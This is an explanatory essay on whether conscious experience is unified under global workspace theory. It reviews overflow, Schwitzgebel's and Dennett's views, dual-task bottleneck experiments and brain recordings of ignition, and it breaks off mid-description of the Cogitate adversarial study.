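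Sperling briefly flashed three rows of four letters. When people tried to report all twelve, they got 4.5 right on average. In another condition, a tone sounded after the letters had disappeared, signaling which row to report. People then got 3.3 of the four letters right on average, whichever row it was. They could not have known in advance which row to concentrate on, so they must have kept about 3.3 letters from every row. That is about ten letters in total (3 × 3.3 = 9.9), more than twice as many as they could report from the whole array.

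Some participants also say that they saw all the letters. Block accepts this and concludes that they experienced all or nearly all of the letters as specific shapes, but that only about four could enter the system that lets people report what they experience. If he is right, step 1 of the argument is false, because people experience letters that the workspace does not broadcast.

Bayne and Chalmers interpret the rows of letters as having phenomenal unity without access unity. Their interpretation does not depend on Block's view that people experience every letter in detail. Even if each position looked like a hazy patch, the person would still experience all the patches as parts of one scene. They likewise argue that split-brain patients' failures in laboratory tests are direct evidence only of a failure of access unity.

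If this interpretation is correct, it is a more serious problem than the missing premise in step 4. Phenomenal unity would extend over things that the workspace cannot hold together, so broadcasting could not produce it. But the interpretation is uncertain, because Bayne and Chalmers themselves mention that people may briefly have internal access to the whole array and that reporting may destroy this access.

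The psychologists Michael Cohen and Nancy Kanwisher and the philosopher Daniel Dennett replied to Block in a way that would save step 1. They argue that people see summary statistics of most of a scene rather than its details. Someone glancing at Sperling's array would experience a block of letters of a certain size and spacing, but would identify only a few. This would explain why the array seems full even though people can report little of it. The other letters could remain in early visual processing for a moment without being experienced, and the tone would direct attention to one row before they faded. On this reading, the figure of ten letters measures what the visual system stores, not what the person experiences.

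There is good evidence that people can know a summary without knowing the items that went into it. *Value associations bias ensemble perception* describes an experiment by Ariely in which people saw up to 16 circles of different sizes for half a second, then judged whether a test circle was larger or smaller than the average of the set. Their estimates of the average were accurate to within about 4 per cent, but they could not identify individual circles. According to *Ensemble perception without phenomenal awareness of elements*, a defining characteristic of this kind of perception is that it does not require conscious access to the individual elements.

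It is harder to show that such summaries make up all that people experience. *An embarrassment of richnesses* points out that if people's experience of the circles were based on an average, every circle should look average in size, but people see that some are larger than others. This objection applies most clearly to a summary made of one or two averages. *Demystifying visual awareness* proposes that the visual system computes many statistics across the whole field of view, using the outputs of filters applied to the image rather than a list of objects. Such a code could represent variety as well as averages, but the more statistics it contains, the harder it is to explain how they all fit through a channel of small capacity.

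People's reports may also be a poor guide to what the summaries contain. *Dissociating implicit and explicit ensemble representations reveals the limits of visual perception* (Hansmann-Roth, Kristjánsson and colleagues, 2021) found that explicit reports of summary statistics underestimate how rich the underlying representations are. This result does not decide between Block and workspace theorists, because Block could count the unreported part as experience and a workspace theorist could count it as unconscious processing.

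Summaries would still help with the problem of seriality, at least for vision. A single summary covers many things, so it could fit into a small workspace and give a whole scene access unity. But a song, the taste of beer and a relaxed mood have no average that could serve as a summary. For experiences in different senses, the workspace theorist still has to say that the workspace holds one compound content, that contents follow each other in rapid succession, or that people experience only what they attend to.

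### Schwitzgebel's model

All the positions so far assume that if the woman at the bar does experience the music, the beer and her mood at the same time, she experiences them together. Schwitzgebel questions this assumption. The idea came to him while he was driving a familiar route and thinking about philosophy. He could accept that he saw the road, felt his hands on the wheel and had conscious thoughts, but he could see no evidence that these had been parts of one experience before he asked himself about it.

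His model from March 2026 combines workspace theory with recurrent processing theory, which explains consciousness by activity that passes back and forth between stages of processing within a sensory system. Specialist processes work mostly on their own, and when the activity in one of them is of the right kind, it produces an experience, whether or not the workspace broadcasts anything. The person at the bar therefore has an experience of music in her auditory system and an experience of beer in her taste system. These experiences don't affect each other much, and they are no more joined than her experience of the music is to that of a friend across the table.

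When she asks herself what she is experiencing, her attention brings both the music and the beer into the workspace, where they become one experience. She then concludes that they were together all along, which is the refrigerator mistake again. A standard workspace theorist uses this mistake to argue that she did not experience the beer before she checked. In Schwitzgebel's model she did experience it, and checking unifies it with her experience of the music.

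The model would suit someone who thinks the workspace is the counterpart of felt unity. People get the impression that their experiences belong together when they reflect on them, which is exactly when the workspace joins those experiences in the model. The rest of the time, their experiences would be separate without their noticing. The workspace would then correspond closely to felt unity, even though most experience would have no phenomenal unity for it to explain.

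Schwitzgebel says the model is probably wrong. He offers it to show that a reasonable theory of consciousness could imply widespread disunity, so philosophers cannot simply assume that experience is unified. The model's assumptions are still worth examining because other models of this kind would need most of them.

It assumes, as Block does, that people have experiences outside attention and that local activity is enough to produce them. A standard workspace theorist rejects both claims. Schwitzgebel also considers a compromise in which unattended processes are neither definitely conscious nor definitely unconscious, just as a colour can be borderline green. A person would then have a unified experience of what she attends to, along with borderline experiences that remain separate.

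The model also assumes that unattended processes have little influence on one another. Benjamin Kinney objected in a comment that the brain constantly combines information from different senses without needing consciousness. In the McGurk effect, for example, the sight of a speaker's lips changes the speech sound that a person hears. Schwitzgebel had already accepted such cases in 2024, but thought they fell far short of showing that some process always connects a dozen different kinds of experience. Experience is probably only partly unified. For example, a driver's thoughts about philosophy may have almost nothing to do with what he sees, but danger on the road stops them at once.

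Schwitzgebel's model also makes the less obvious assumption that experiences remain separate if the processes behind them do not interact. Bayne and Chalmers would reject this, since they hold that contents can be parts of one experience without being jointly available. The argument from broadcasting depends on a related assumption, that jointly available contents are experienced together. On both assumptions, the flow of information in the brain is a guide to phenomenal unity, so someone who doubts one has reason to doubt the other.

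The difficulty from seriality arises again at the moment of checking, because the model has the music and the beer enter the workspace simultaneously and combine there. A workspace that took one content at a time could not allow this, so the model needs either a workspace that can hold several contents at once or an account of how they form a compound.

### What could test the model

To try to catch experience before reflection alters it, Schwitzgebel suggests setting an alarm to go off at random and immediately judging whether the experiences of the last moment were unified. He tried this a few times over one week and found the judgement difficult. People are fairly good at reporting what they were thinking about, but much less reliable about structural features of experience, such as how detailed the edge of a mental image is. Unity is also a structural feature. One reader of the 2024 essay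 suggested that introspection might break up an experience that had been unified, and reports alone could not rule this out.

A better test would look for effects on behaviour. Kinney reasoned that if the brain joined separate streams, it should sometimes make mistakes, such as combining sensations from two senses with the wrong timing or location. He was sceptical because he knew of no such errors. But the model predicts errors only where streams meet, and attention to a stream brings it into the workspace, where, according to the model, it becomes unified. Experimenters would therefore need to find an unattended stream that affects a person in a misleading way.

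Schwitzgebel's best example is a background noise that suddenly stops. A person who had not been aware of any annoyance feels relieved and can concentrate better. He would say that experiences of the noise and the annoyance had been going on separately from her main line of thought. But perhaps an unconscious process affected her mood, and her first relevant experience was the relief. Schwitzgebel admits that such tests will be open to more than one interpretation. To favour his model, an experiment would need independent evidence that the unattended process was conscious, and researchers who disagree about overflow also disagree about what would count as such evidence.

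### Dennett and "fame in the brain"

Schwitzgebel assumes that there is a fact about whether the taste of the beer was separate from the music before anyone checked. Dennett denied that there have to be such facts. He was arguing against what he called Cartesian materialism, the view that there is a place or process in the brain where everything comes together and the person becomes conscious of it. Descartes thought that the body presents things to an immaterial mind, and Dennett compared the place where this happens to a theatre. Many scientists who reject the immaterial mind still suppose that the brain has such a place or process.

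Vraný traces part of the appeal of this picture to the way people describe their own judgements. Someone says, "I judged the wine to be sweet because it seemed sweet to me." This sounds like a report of two events, in which the wine first seems sweet and the person then judges that it is. Dennett replied that nobody has ever observed the first event causing the second. In his view, there is no fact about how things seem to a person beyond how she would report or judge them. If so, once the brain has identified a content, it does not have to present that content to anyone.

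The same reasoning applies to time. When two lights flash one after the other in different places, people may see a single light move across the gap. The brain cannot place the light in the middle of its path until the second flash arrives, because it has no earlier information about the direction of movement. Perhaps the brain delays the experience until it has worked out the movement. Or perhaps the person experiences two separate flashes, and a false memory of movement replaces them almost immediately. Dennett argued that neither the person nor an outside observer could distinguish these accounts, and that there is no precise moment of becoming conscious that would make one of them correct.

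Baars also used a theatre to explain his theory, but Vraný points out that the audience in his theatre is made up of all the specialist processes, with no inner person among them. So workspace theory does not contain the viewer Dennett objected to. It still has a stage, with one medium that a content has to enter and, in the neural version, a moment of ignition when it does.

Dennett's alternative, "fame in the brain", has no stage either. A singer's fame consists of enough people knowing her songs, talking about her and copying her clothes. Similarly, a content is conscious to the extent that it influences many other processes, such as speech, memory and the control of action. Many processes compete for influence, and the winners do not have to gather in one place. Dennett's account keeps the important part of broadcasting, the wide influence of some contents, without a single medium or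 an inner viewer.

On Dennett's view, fame also comes in degrees, which is a difference from the neural workspace that experiments could test. In Dehaene's version, a content either ignites and becomes available everywhere or it does not, whereas a famous content might reach only some processes. In his draft chapter on the theory, Schwitzgebel mentions visual illusions in which this seems to happen. A person says that one of two equal-sized objects looks smaller, but she opens her fingers equally wide when she reaches for them, so the correct size guides her hand but not what she says.

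Defenders of ignition can treat such cases as exceptions, or say that vision guides the hand through an unconscious route outside the workspace. They can also say that people fail to report brief or subtle experiences. A few illusions are therefore not enough to refute ignition. The evidence against it would be stronger if contents that people call conscious were commonly available to some of the relevant processes and not to others.

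If that were common, step 2 of the argument from broadcasting would fail, because different contents would have different consumers. Unity could then hold for some pairs of contents and not for others. Schwitzgebel describes someone sitting on a wet park bench who sees the trees, feels the damp and remembers how small the trees used to be. The sight of the trees might be unified with the feeling of damp, and the damp with the memory, without the sight being unified with the memory.

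Dennett's view also avoids the difficulty raised by seriality. The person only has to judge later that she experienced the music, the beer and the mood at the same time. They need not have been present together at any instant, since in his view there was no further fact about how they seemed to her. His argument therefore does not need the extra premise that contents available together are experienced together. But anyone who thinks there was something it was like to taste the beer before the question came up will object that he has left that out.

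The psychologist Susan Blackmore, quoted by a reader of Schwitzgebel's 2024 essay, told her students to ask themselves "Am I conscious now?" as often as they could each day. They often reported that they always seemed to be conscious when they asked, but became less and less sure whether they had been conscious a moment before. A standard workspace theorist could say that the question brought contents into the workspace. Schwitzgebel could say that it joined separate experiences. Blackmore's own explanation is close to Dennett's. She thinks many things go on in the brain at any time, none of them definitely in or out of consciousness, and that when a person asks the question, the brain makes up a story about what was in the stream of consciousness a moment earlier.

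## Dual-task experiments on the central bottleneck

Blackmore's students had only their memory of the moment before the question, so they could not check their reports. Response times do not depend on such memories. If the workspace takes one content at a time, two quick tasks that both need it should interfere with each other, and the pattern of the delay should show which stage of processing has to wait. A central bottleneck is a stage that can serve only one task, or very few, at a time.

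### The psychological refractory period

In a typical experiment, a person hears a tone and presses a key to show whether it was high or low. Shortly afterwards she sees a letter and presses another key to show which letter it was. The experimenter varies the gap between the two. When the gap is a second, each response takes about as long as it would alone. As the gap shrinks, the response to the letter takes longer, while the time taken to respond to the tone hardly changes. This delay is called the psychological refractory period.

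The usual explanation divides each task into three stages: perceiving the stimulus, deciding which response goes with it, and carrying it out. According to *The working memory costs of a central attentional bottleneck in multitasking*, perception and movement can mostly proceed in parallel with another task, but the decision cannot.

Suppose each task takes 100 milliseconds for perception, 150 for the central decision and 150 for the response, so either task alone takes 400. The tone sounds at time zero, so its decision runs from 100 to 250 milliseconds, and the letter's decision cannot start until that one ends.

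| Gap between tone and letter | Person has perceived the letter | Decision about the letter starts | Response to the letter ends | Response time, counted from the letter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 ms | 100 ms | 250 ms | 550 ms | 550 ms |
| 50 ms | 150 ms | 250 ms | 550 ms | 500 ms |
| 150 ms | 250 ms | 250 ms | 550 ms | 400 ms |
| 300 ms | 400 ms | 400 ms | 700 ms | 400 ms |

For a gap of *g* milliseconds, the response time is 400 + max(0, 150 − *g*) milliseconds. While the gap is shorter than 150 milliseconds, showing the letter 10 milliseconds earlier doesn't make the response happen any earlier, so the response time increases by 10 milliseconds. This one-for-one increase is a sign of queuing. If the two tasks only distracted the person from each other, there would be no reason for the increase to match the change in the gap exactly.

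With these numbers, a bottleneck in the response stage would produce the same response times, so the exchange does not show where the queue is. To find it, experimenters lengthen one stage of the letter task. Suppose a faint letter takes 50 milliseconds longer to perceive. At a long gap, the response takes 450 milliseconds instead of 400. At a gap of zero, it still takes 550, because the extra 50 milliseconds of perception fall within the wait. But if the decision takes 50 milliseconds longer, the response at a gap of zero takes 600, because the decision cannot start until the wait ends. If the queue were for the response stage, the longer decision would also fit within the wait, and the response would still take 550.

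Marti, Sigman and Dehaene (2012), in *A shared cortical bottleneck underlying Attentional Blink and Psychological Refractory Period*, cite studies in which a weaker stimulus slowed the response less at short gaps between stimuli than at long ones. Sigman and Dehaene had also separated the stages of a single number-comparison task. *The Bottleneck of Central Processing* (2005), a summary of that work, says that the stage between perception and movement contributed significantly to the variation in response times.

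The best reason to think there is a single central stage is that the delay occurs even between tasks that have little in common. People hear one stimulus and see the other, and can answer one by voice and the other by hand. If hearing and vision each had their own process for choosing responses, neither task would have to wait for the other.

### The attentional blink

Sometimes the later stimulus seems to disappear altogether. In a typical experiment, a person watches a rapid stream of letters and must report the two digits hidden in it. If the digits appear within about half a second of each other, she often misses the second. This failure, called the attentional blink, often doesn't occur when the second digit immediately follows the first.

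Workspace theorists attribute the blink to the same queue that causes the refractory period. While the later stimulus waits, a short-lived sensory memory keeps a trace of it. If the trace lasts until the central stage is free, the person responds late. If the trace fades first, she doesn't see the stimulus. In lecture slides from the Collège de France (2026), Dehaene predicts from this that when two tasks overlap, the early part of the brain's response to the later stimulus should be normal, and only the late part should be delayed or collapse.

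Some findings make it harder to explain the attentional blink as a fixed period during which nothing can enter the workspace. *Research snap-shot*, a forum post about workspace theory, mentions that people can detect three targets in a row, and that they do better when trying to remember the whole sequence than when trying to pick out a few characters. Perhaps adjacent targets enter the workspace together as one compound content.

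### One cause for both effects?

Marti and colleagues looked for the refractory period and the blink in the same people, with the same stimuli. They showed a stream of letters at ten per second and played a tone with the third letter. A target letter, Y or Z, followed the tone by 100, 200, 400 or 900 milliseconds, or did not appear. Participants pressed a key for the pitch of the tone and then one for the letter, both as fast as they could. The researchers counted a trial as a blink if the participant gave no response to a target letter. Meanwhile, sensors around the head recorded the magnetic fields that brain activity produces.

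Response times to the letter followed much the same pattern as in the worked example. Shortening the gap from 200 to 100 milliseconds added about 100 milliseconds to the response time. Participants also missed the letter more often when they had been slow to respond to the tone, as expected if a longer wait gives the letter's trace more time to fade.

Four waves of brain activity distinguished target letters from the other letters. The first two came about 270 and 350 milliseconds after the letter, regardless of what the participant was doing about the tone. The other two normally came at about 430 and 550 milliseconds, in parietal areas and then also in frontal areas. These later waves were delayed when the gap was short, and delayed further when the participant responded slowly to the tone. On trials with a blink, the early waves were present but the late ones were much weaker. The brain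 had therefore identified a Y or Z as a target even when the participant gave no sign of having seen it.

The waves that came late in the refractory period were the same ones that almost vanished in the blink, which is good evidence for a common cause. But the sample was small. All 18 people with usable response times showed the delay, although six of them blinked on fewer than 10 per cent of trials at the shortest gap. The brain analysis covered ten people, all of whom blinked. A missing key press is also an imperfect measure of not seeing, because someone who saw the letter but gave up on responding would count as having blinked.

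People who seldom show an attentional blink may still be subject to the bottleneck. Martens, Korucuoglu and colleagues (2010), in *Quick Minds Slowed Down*, studied people who show no blink in the usual task. Their results suggest that these people select targets early by using the difference between letters and digits. When only a character's rotation marked it as a target, even they had a substantial blink.

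*Dual task interference on early perceptual processing* argues that Marti and colleagues may have missed earlier effects because judging the tone was too easy and participants only had to detect the letter. The second reason is doubtful, because participants had to press different keys for Y and Z. But if a demanding central decision also disturbs early perception, as the article concludes, parallel perception and serial decision are less sharply separated than in the three-stage model.

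Another result is harder to explain with a single bottleneck. *Concurrent brain responses to separate auditory and visual targets* reports a strong attentional blink when people had to identify two sounds or two visual targets 100 or 300 milliseconds apart, but no significant blink at any gap when one target was a sound and the other was visual. Marti and colleagues did find a blink between a sound and a letter, perhaps because their participants had to respond to the sound quickly and then switch to a different task. They accept that switching may contribute, but regard it as part of the central stage. If a blink between the senses requires these extra demands, though, much of the ordinary blink may come from limits within each sense.

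The bottleneck for choosing responses is probably not the only one. *Central as well as Peripheral Attentional Bottlenecks in Dual-Task Performance* notes that people can have trouble with overlapping tasks even when they have no response to choose. *Distinct neural bases of subcomponents of the attentional blink* found that separable brain processes underlie the blink's effects on detecting a target and on telling it apart from others. These findings are compatible with a central bottleneck, but a delay or a missed target does not by itself show that two contents competed for the workspace.

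The link between the queue and consciousness rests partly on an earlier experiment, in which Marti and other colleagues asked people to judge when the later stimulus had appeared. When it appeared during the refractory period, people placed it near the end of the first task, as if they had become aware of it only then. Someone who agrees with Block could say that they experienced it at once and soon forgot. Marti and colleagues admit that this is almost impossible to refute for the blink, but think it fits badly with the misjudged times. The misjudgement could still be an error of memory. Either way, people do not notice how long the stimulus waited, which may help their thinking seem continuous.

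### What practice changes

People who have practised two tasks for a long time can sometimes do both at once with almost no delay. In *Virtually Perfect Time Sharing in Dual-Task Performance*, Schumacher, Seymour and colleagues (2001) had eight students say "one", "two" or "three" to a low, medium or high tone, and press one of three keys according to the position of a circle that appeared at the same time as the tone. The researchers told the students to give the tasks equal priority, let them respond in either order, and paid bonuses for fast, correct responses.

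In the first session that combined the tasks, people responded 121 milliseconds slower by voice and 46 milliseconds slower by hand than in blocks with only one task. By the fifth session, after about 2,000 trials per task, these slowdowns had fallen to 11 and 4 milliseconds, and neither was statistically reliable. Schumacher and colleagues argued that a fixed bottleneck should have left a slowdown of 100 milliseconds or more.

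The bottleneck could have remained if practice shortened the central stage enough that the two decisions no longer overlapped. By the fifth session, people took 283 milliseconds to respond to the circle and 456 to respond to the tone. Suppose they perceived the circle in 80 milliseconds, decided on a key in another 50, and needed 140 to perceive the tone. The decision about the circle would end at 130 milliseconds, 10 before the decision about the tone began. Neither task would have to wait, even though the central stage could handle only one at a time. Researchers call this a latent bottleneck.

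Schumacher and colleagues ran two more experiments to answer objections of this kind. They had the same people respond to the tone before the circle, which appeared 50 to 1,000 milliseconds after the tone. A large delay returned when the gap was short. The researchers concluded that people can postpone a task because of the instructions, even when they are able to do both at once. But a latent bottleneck could also produce this delay, since the new timing and order might make both decisions need the bottleneck at the same time.

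In the other experiment, 11 new participants had a more confusing assignment of keys to positions, so that the two tasks took about equally long. After six sessions, doing both tasks together still made voice responses an average of 96 milliseconds slower and hand responses 56 milliseconds slower. Some participants hardly slowed at all while others slowed a lot, which Schumacher and colleagues attributed to a preference for daring or cautious scheduling. This experiment is the more serious challenge to a fixed bottleneck, because decisions in tasks of similar length should overlap more often. They could still fail to overlap if a participant perceived one stimulus faster and took longer over the response.

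Later studies have favoured the latent bottleneck. *Virtually no evidence for virtually perfect time-sharing* (2004) found reliable interference in two experiments that reduced confounding effects in the earlier designs. Torsten Schubert, Roman Liepelt and Tilo Strobach trained people for up to 12 days to judge the size of a circle with the hand and the pitch of a sound with the voice. According to Carrier Management (2026), they concluded that processing was still not completely parallel, and even small changes to the tasks made people slower and less accurate. Marti and colleagues cite a study with more than 10,000 trials in which practice shortened the central decisions but did not make them parallel.

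Training studies by Paul Dux and colleagues also suggest that practice speeds up the bottleneck. Their brain scans showed faster processing in the prefrontal cortex after training, not a shift to a route that bypassed it. The same post, *Research snap-shot*, describes a result of this kind as a reason to doubt that easy tasks bypass the workspace.

Baars expects a practised task to stop needing the workspace, so he could explain near-perfect time sharing by saying that a specialist processor had taken over. If the tasks still interfered with each other, he could say that the practised task still needed the workspace. Practice experiments therefore test his version only if researchers can tell independently whether a task still uses the workspace. Marti and colleagues' version is easier to refute because they predict that training will not eliminate the refractory period.

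### A choice to take turns, or a shared capacity

Schumacher and colleagues think people could make several decisions at once but often choose not to. *Sequential adjustments of task-pair control in dual-task contexts* describes a family of accounts in which the bottleneck reflects this strategic choice. Taking turns can be sensible because someone who has to match two stimuli with two responses is less likely to mix them up if she handles one pair at a time. If these accounts are right, the single line of thought might partly be a strategy that people could relax when there was little risk of confusion.

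*Cognitive control and meta-control in dual-task coordination* describes other accounts, in which both tasks share the central stage's capacity at the same time. In the worked example with a gap of zero, an even split would make each decision take 300 milliseconds instead of 150. The person would respond to the letter at 550 milliseconds (100 + 300 + 150), as with a strict queue, but she would respond to the tone at 550 instead of 400.

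The response to the tone is usually as fast as before, which favours a queue. In the experiment by Marti and colleagues, the late brain waves for the letter were also delayed but did not last significantly longer, whereas sharing should have stretched them. Neither result rules out sharing. People who have to answer the tone first have good reason to give it all the capacity, and sharing would then produce the same results as a queue. With only ten people, the recordings could also have missed a modest stretching, and the last wave tended to be larger after slow responses to the tone.

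### Ten bits per second

Human behaviour is slow even when there is only one task. Zheng and Meister (2024), in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, estimate that people act on about 10 bits of information per second. One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. A fast typist produces 120 words a minute, or two words a second. At five characters per word, and about one bit per character because English text is so predictable, the rate is

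2 × 5 × 1 = 10 bits per second.

Other activities give similar figures. A Rubik's cube has about 2⁶⁵ arrangements, so identifying one takes about 65 bits. One champion inspected a cube for about 5.5 seconds before solving it blindfolded, a rate of about 12 bits per second. A record holder at memorising packs of cards reached about 18 bits per second. Zheng and Meister estimate that the senses take in about a billion bits per second, or 100 million times as much.

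The figure of 10 bits per second is an order-of-magnitude estimate. Their table runs from about 5 bits per second for memorising binary digits to between 30 and 50 for recognising objects. It gives 39 for speech, although they think that figure is too high because speech is redundant. The estimate counts only information that changes the outcome of a task, so, as *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026) explains, it includes which key someone presses but not slight differences in how hard they press it. According to Case Western Reserve University's *Med's Britton Sauerbrei examines a new study* (2025), the neuroscientist Britton Sauerbrei called the findings on conscious tasks "airtight" but noted that unconscious processes such as walking could have much higher rates.

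A low rate does not show that there is a single queue, because two independent processes that each handled 5 bits per second would also add up to 10. Zheng and Meister support the claim that central processing is serial with other evidence, including the refractory period and the fact that people at a party follow only one conversation.

More usefully, Zheng and Meister show how odd the limit is. A simulated circuit of 2,000 neurons can reproduce many findings about simple decisions, and hundreds of such circuits would fit into one square millimetre of cortex. A fruit fly has fewer than 200,000 neurons, and the human prefrontal cortex has enough for about 5,000 flies. A shortage of neurons therefore can't explain why people have to choose one response at a time, and Zheng and Meister say that nobody has convincingly identified the scarce resource. *Pseudo‐mechanistic Explanations in Psychology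 and Cognitive Neuroscience* similarly criticises research on the refractory period for assigning the delay to a stage called response selection without explaining why that stage overloads more easily than the others.

### Why sharing representations would create a queue

Sebastian Musslick and Jonathan Cohen propose that the limit comes from tasks sharing representations, the patterns of activity that stand for things such as colours and words. Suppose someone sees coloured words and learns four tasks: saying the colour, reading the word aloud, pressing a key for the colour and pressing a key for the word. Using one representation of colour for both colour tasks and one representation of words for both word tasks is efficient, because what she learns about telling colours apart while naming them also helps when she presses keys for them.

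Now she tries to say the colour while pressing a key for the word. The two tasks use different information and different responses, but the representation of colour is also connected to the keys, and the representation of the word is also connected to speech. If both representations are active, the voice and the hand each receive two conflicting signals. She can avoid the conflict by doing one task at a time. She could also develop separate pathways for the two tasks, but this would take practice, and she would lose some of the benefit of sharing representations.

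This account explains why adding neurons might not help, since the problem is crossed connections. It also fits the practice experiments. A person who had developed separate pathways for two tasks could do both at once, but might get worse when the tasks changed slightly, because the pathways suited only the original versions. Schubert and his colleagues took this sensitivity to small changes as evidence for a latent bottleneck, but separate pathways would also produce it, so their result does not clearly favour either explanation.

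The proposal may also partly explain why the workspace is limited, which workspace theory had not done. Broadcasting to every specialist process is an extreme case of sharing, and two unrelated broadcasts could mix in every process that received them. But tasks can share representations without a workspace. Many local conflicts between pairs of tasks could force people to take turns even if no single medium carried all the tasks.

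The two explanations differ on what should happen with two new tasks that share no representations. If both tasks need conscious access, workspace theory predicts that they will still interfere, while Musslick and Cohen's proposal predicts no such interference. The experiment would be hard to run because people usually learn a new task using representations they already have. The tasks most likely to have separate representations are therefore the ones people have practised most, rather than new ones.

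### A queue without a single reasoner

A bottleneck in choosing responses could explain why the woman in the kitchen has to stop planning the menu to answer her friend. But her two decisions could still come from separate processes that take turns. Shoppers at a store with one till also have to take turns, but that doesn't mean one person planned all their shopping.

A queue also does not give access unity. If the central stage handles the tone and then the letter, the person makes both responses, but nothing in the three-stage model combines the tone with the letter. To report that the high tone came with a Y, she needs some way to keep the first result until the second arrives. The workspace, with its connections to memory, might provide this, but the refractory period is evidence only that one task waits for the other. The same delay occurs in split-brain patients, whose hemispheres cannot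 share all their information.

The central stage does more than coordinate. In the simulation that Marti and colleagues use to explain their results, "router" neurons accumulate sensory evidence until one response reaches a threshold. Other neurons set which stimuli go with which responses, so the same router can serve different tasks. The router thus selects flexibly among existing responses, but it does not compute the consequences of each one.

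Zheng and Meister also suggest that the billions of neurons in areas such as the prefrontal cortex may route information between tasks. Making tea takes about 45 brief subtasks, each using the senses and muscles differently, so the brain has to reconnect its processes many times a minute. They call a related idea, that the prefrontal cortex contains thousands of small modules for such subtasks, very speculative. If it were right, one line of action could depend on many separate modules.

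Planning may have a similar limit. Zheng and Meister point out that even chess grandmasters consider possible moves one at a time, although comparing many lines of play in parallel would be a great advantage. The search might take place in the central stage, or specialized processes might do the searching and pass only their results through that stage one at a time. Both arrangements would produce a queue, so experiments with tones and letters cannot distinguish them.

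## Brain recordings of ignition and broadcast

Response times show that one task waits for another, but they don't show what happens to a result after the wait. Workspace theory predicts that the result will either spread suddenly across the brain, which is called ignition, or hardly spread at all. Recordings of brain activity can test this prediction and show whether the spread depends on people having to report what they noticed.

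### A vowel in noise

Dehaene and Naccache count ignition among the signatures of conscious access that are "now well established". Some of the older evidence was that the late part of the brain's average response rose steeply near the stimulus strength at which people began to notice the stimulus. Sergent, Corazzol and colleagues pointed out in *Bifurcation in brain dynamics reveals a signature of conscious processing* (2021) that a steep rise in the average does not show that ignition occurs.

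Suppose late activity has a value of 0 without ignition and 10 with it. If half the trials ignite, the average is 5. But the average is also 5 if every trial produces a middling response. The difference lies in how much the trials vary. If a proportion *p* of them ignites, the standard deviation is

10 × √(p(1 − p)),

which is 5 when half of them ignite, 3 when one in ten or nine in ten do, and 0 when none or all do. Ignition should therefore make responses most variable near the threshold. A gradual response has no reason to vary more there than elsewhere.

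Sergent and colleagues recorded from 64 electrodes on the scalps of 20 people. Each trial contained either continuous noise alone or the same noise with a French vowel, "a" or "e", lasting 200 milliseconds. The vowel had one of five strengths, with the middle one near most people's threshold of hearing. In one session of 960 trials, participants said which vowel they had heard and rated how audible it had been by placing a cursor on a scale. Near the threshold, their ratings fell into two clusters, one around zero and one above the middle of the scale.

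The brain responses also split into two groups, but only after about 250 milliseconds. Until then, they grew with the strength of the vowel and were not unusually variable near the threshold. Afterward, their variability peaked near the threshold. The researchers compared a model in which trials split into two groups with one in which the response rises smoothly, and the splitting model was clearly better for most of the period from 250 to 700 milliseconds. It also predicted what people would report, although the researchers had fitted it without using their answers. Given one trial on which a person heard the vowel and one on which she did not, it ranked the heard trial higher more than three-quarters of the time.

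This favours ignition over Dennett's view that fame in the brain comes in degrees, but only partly, because a stronger vowel still produced more late activity when people did hear it. Whether a sound enters the workspace seems to be close to all-or-none, but how much activity it then causes can vary.

### Taking away the report

On another day, the same people listened to the same vowels but had no task to do with them. Between sounds they clicked when a green circle appeared, answered quiz questions or just clicked to continue. At random moments they answered an on-screen question about what was on their mind, with "the sound" as one of four possible answers.

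Workspace theorists had proposed the P300, a large positive wave that begins about 300 milliseconds or more after a stimulus, as a signature of conscious access. The P300 disappeared when people had no task involving the sounds. Other late activity continued until about 700 milliseconds. Its variability still peaked, but at somewhat stronger vowels than when they had a task, as expected when attention is elsewhere. People chose "the sound" in 19 per cent of their answers, and activity between 250 and 700 milliseconds after a vowel predicted when they would choose it.

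The late activity in the listening session also seems to be part of the activity in the reporting session. A classifier, a program that learns to recognise patterns, was trained on the reporting session and recognised the late activity in the listening session almost as well as one trained on the listening session itself. A classifier trained on the listening session missed much of the activity in the reporting session. The supplementary motor area, which helps prepare movements, became active only when people had to answer.

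Ignition is probably more than preparation for a report. The experiment did not remove reports entirely, since anyone who knew that the question might come could have paid attention to the sounds in order to answer it. Seven other people who did only the listening session showed the same pattern, so it is unlikely that the others were silently repeating the earlier task. However, these seven also had to answer the question.

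The evidence for a broadcast is weaker. Scalp electrodes locate brain activity only roughly. Sergent and colleagues traced the late activity of the listening session to temporal and lower frontal areas, but they admit that the frontal part may be temporal lobe signal that the method misplaced. If so, the vowel caused sustained activity in hearing areas without reaching a wider network. This would be ignition without broadcast, and recurrent processing theory could explain it just as well.

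They prefer another interpretation, in which a wide network shares the sound and holds it for several hundred milliseconds "with no specific agenda". They call this network a global playground, which becomes a global workspace when a task adds decision processes. On this view, people can be conscious of something before any process evaluates it or chooses an action, so conscious access itself would not include the evaluation that a general search needs.

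Electrodes inside the frontal cortex avoid the problem of location. Dehaene's lecture *La “distillation” des corrélats neuronaux de la perception consciente* (2026) describes several such recordings in monkeys. In one, by Vishal Kapoor and colleagues, upward and downward movement competed for the monkey's perception, which alternated between them while the stimulus stayed the same. The monkey's eyes followed the movement it perceived, so it did not have to report anything. Prefrontal neurons that responded more strongly to one direction switched on and off with the perceived direction. In another study, researchers could tell from prefrontal activity which of 10 to 15 pictures a monkey was viewing, even when five pictures appeared within half a second.

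These results count against an earlier brain-scanning study by Stefan Frässle and colleagues. They found that frontal activity fell sharply when people no longer had to report which of two competing images they saw, and concluded that frontal areas serve introspection and action rather than perception. Dehaene replies that the scanner may not have been sensitive enough. The study of competing movements supports him better than the study of rapidly shown pictures, because a response to a picture could occur whether or not the monkey was conscious of it.

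### Three predictions and what became of them

The Cogitate Consortium tested the neuronal workspace against integrated information theory, which identifies consciousness with a network's power to influence its own state and places it mainly at the back of the cortex. The consortium's researchers favour neither theory, and supporters of both agreed on the design and the criteria for failure before anyone saw the data. *An adversarial collaboration protocol for testing contrasting predictions of global neuronal workspace* (Melloni, Mudrik and colleagues, 2023) describes the plan. The results appeared in Nature as *Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Ferrante, Gorska-Klimowska and colleagues, 2025). Of the 256 participants, 120 lay in a brain scanner, 102 sat under sensors that record magnetic fields, and 34 were epilepsy patients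 with electrodes inside their skulls.

Participants saw clear pictures of faces, objects, letters and letter-like shapes, one at a time, for 0.5, 1 or 1.5 seconds. In each block they looked for two particular pictures, either a face and an object or a letter and a letter-like shape, and the other two categories were irrelevant. The pictures faced left, right or forward, which never mattered for the task.

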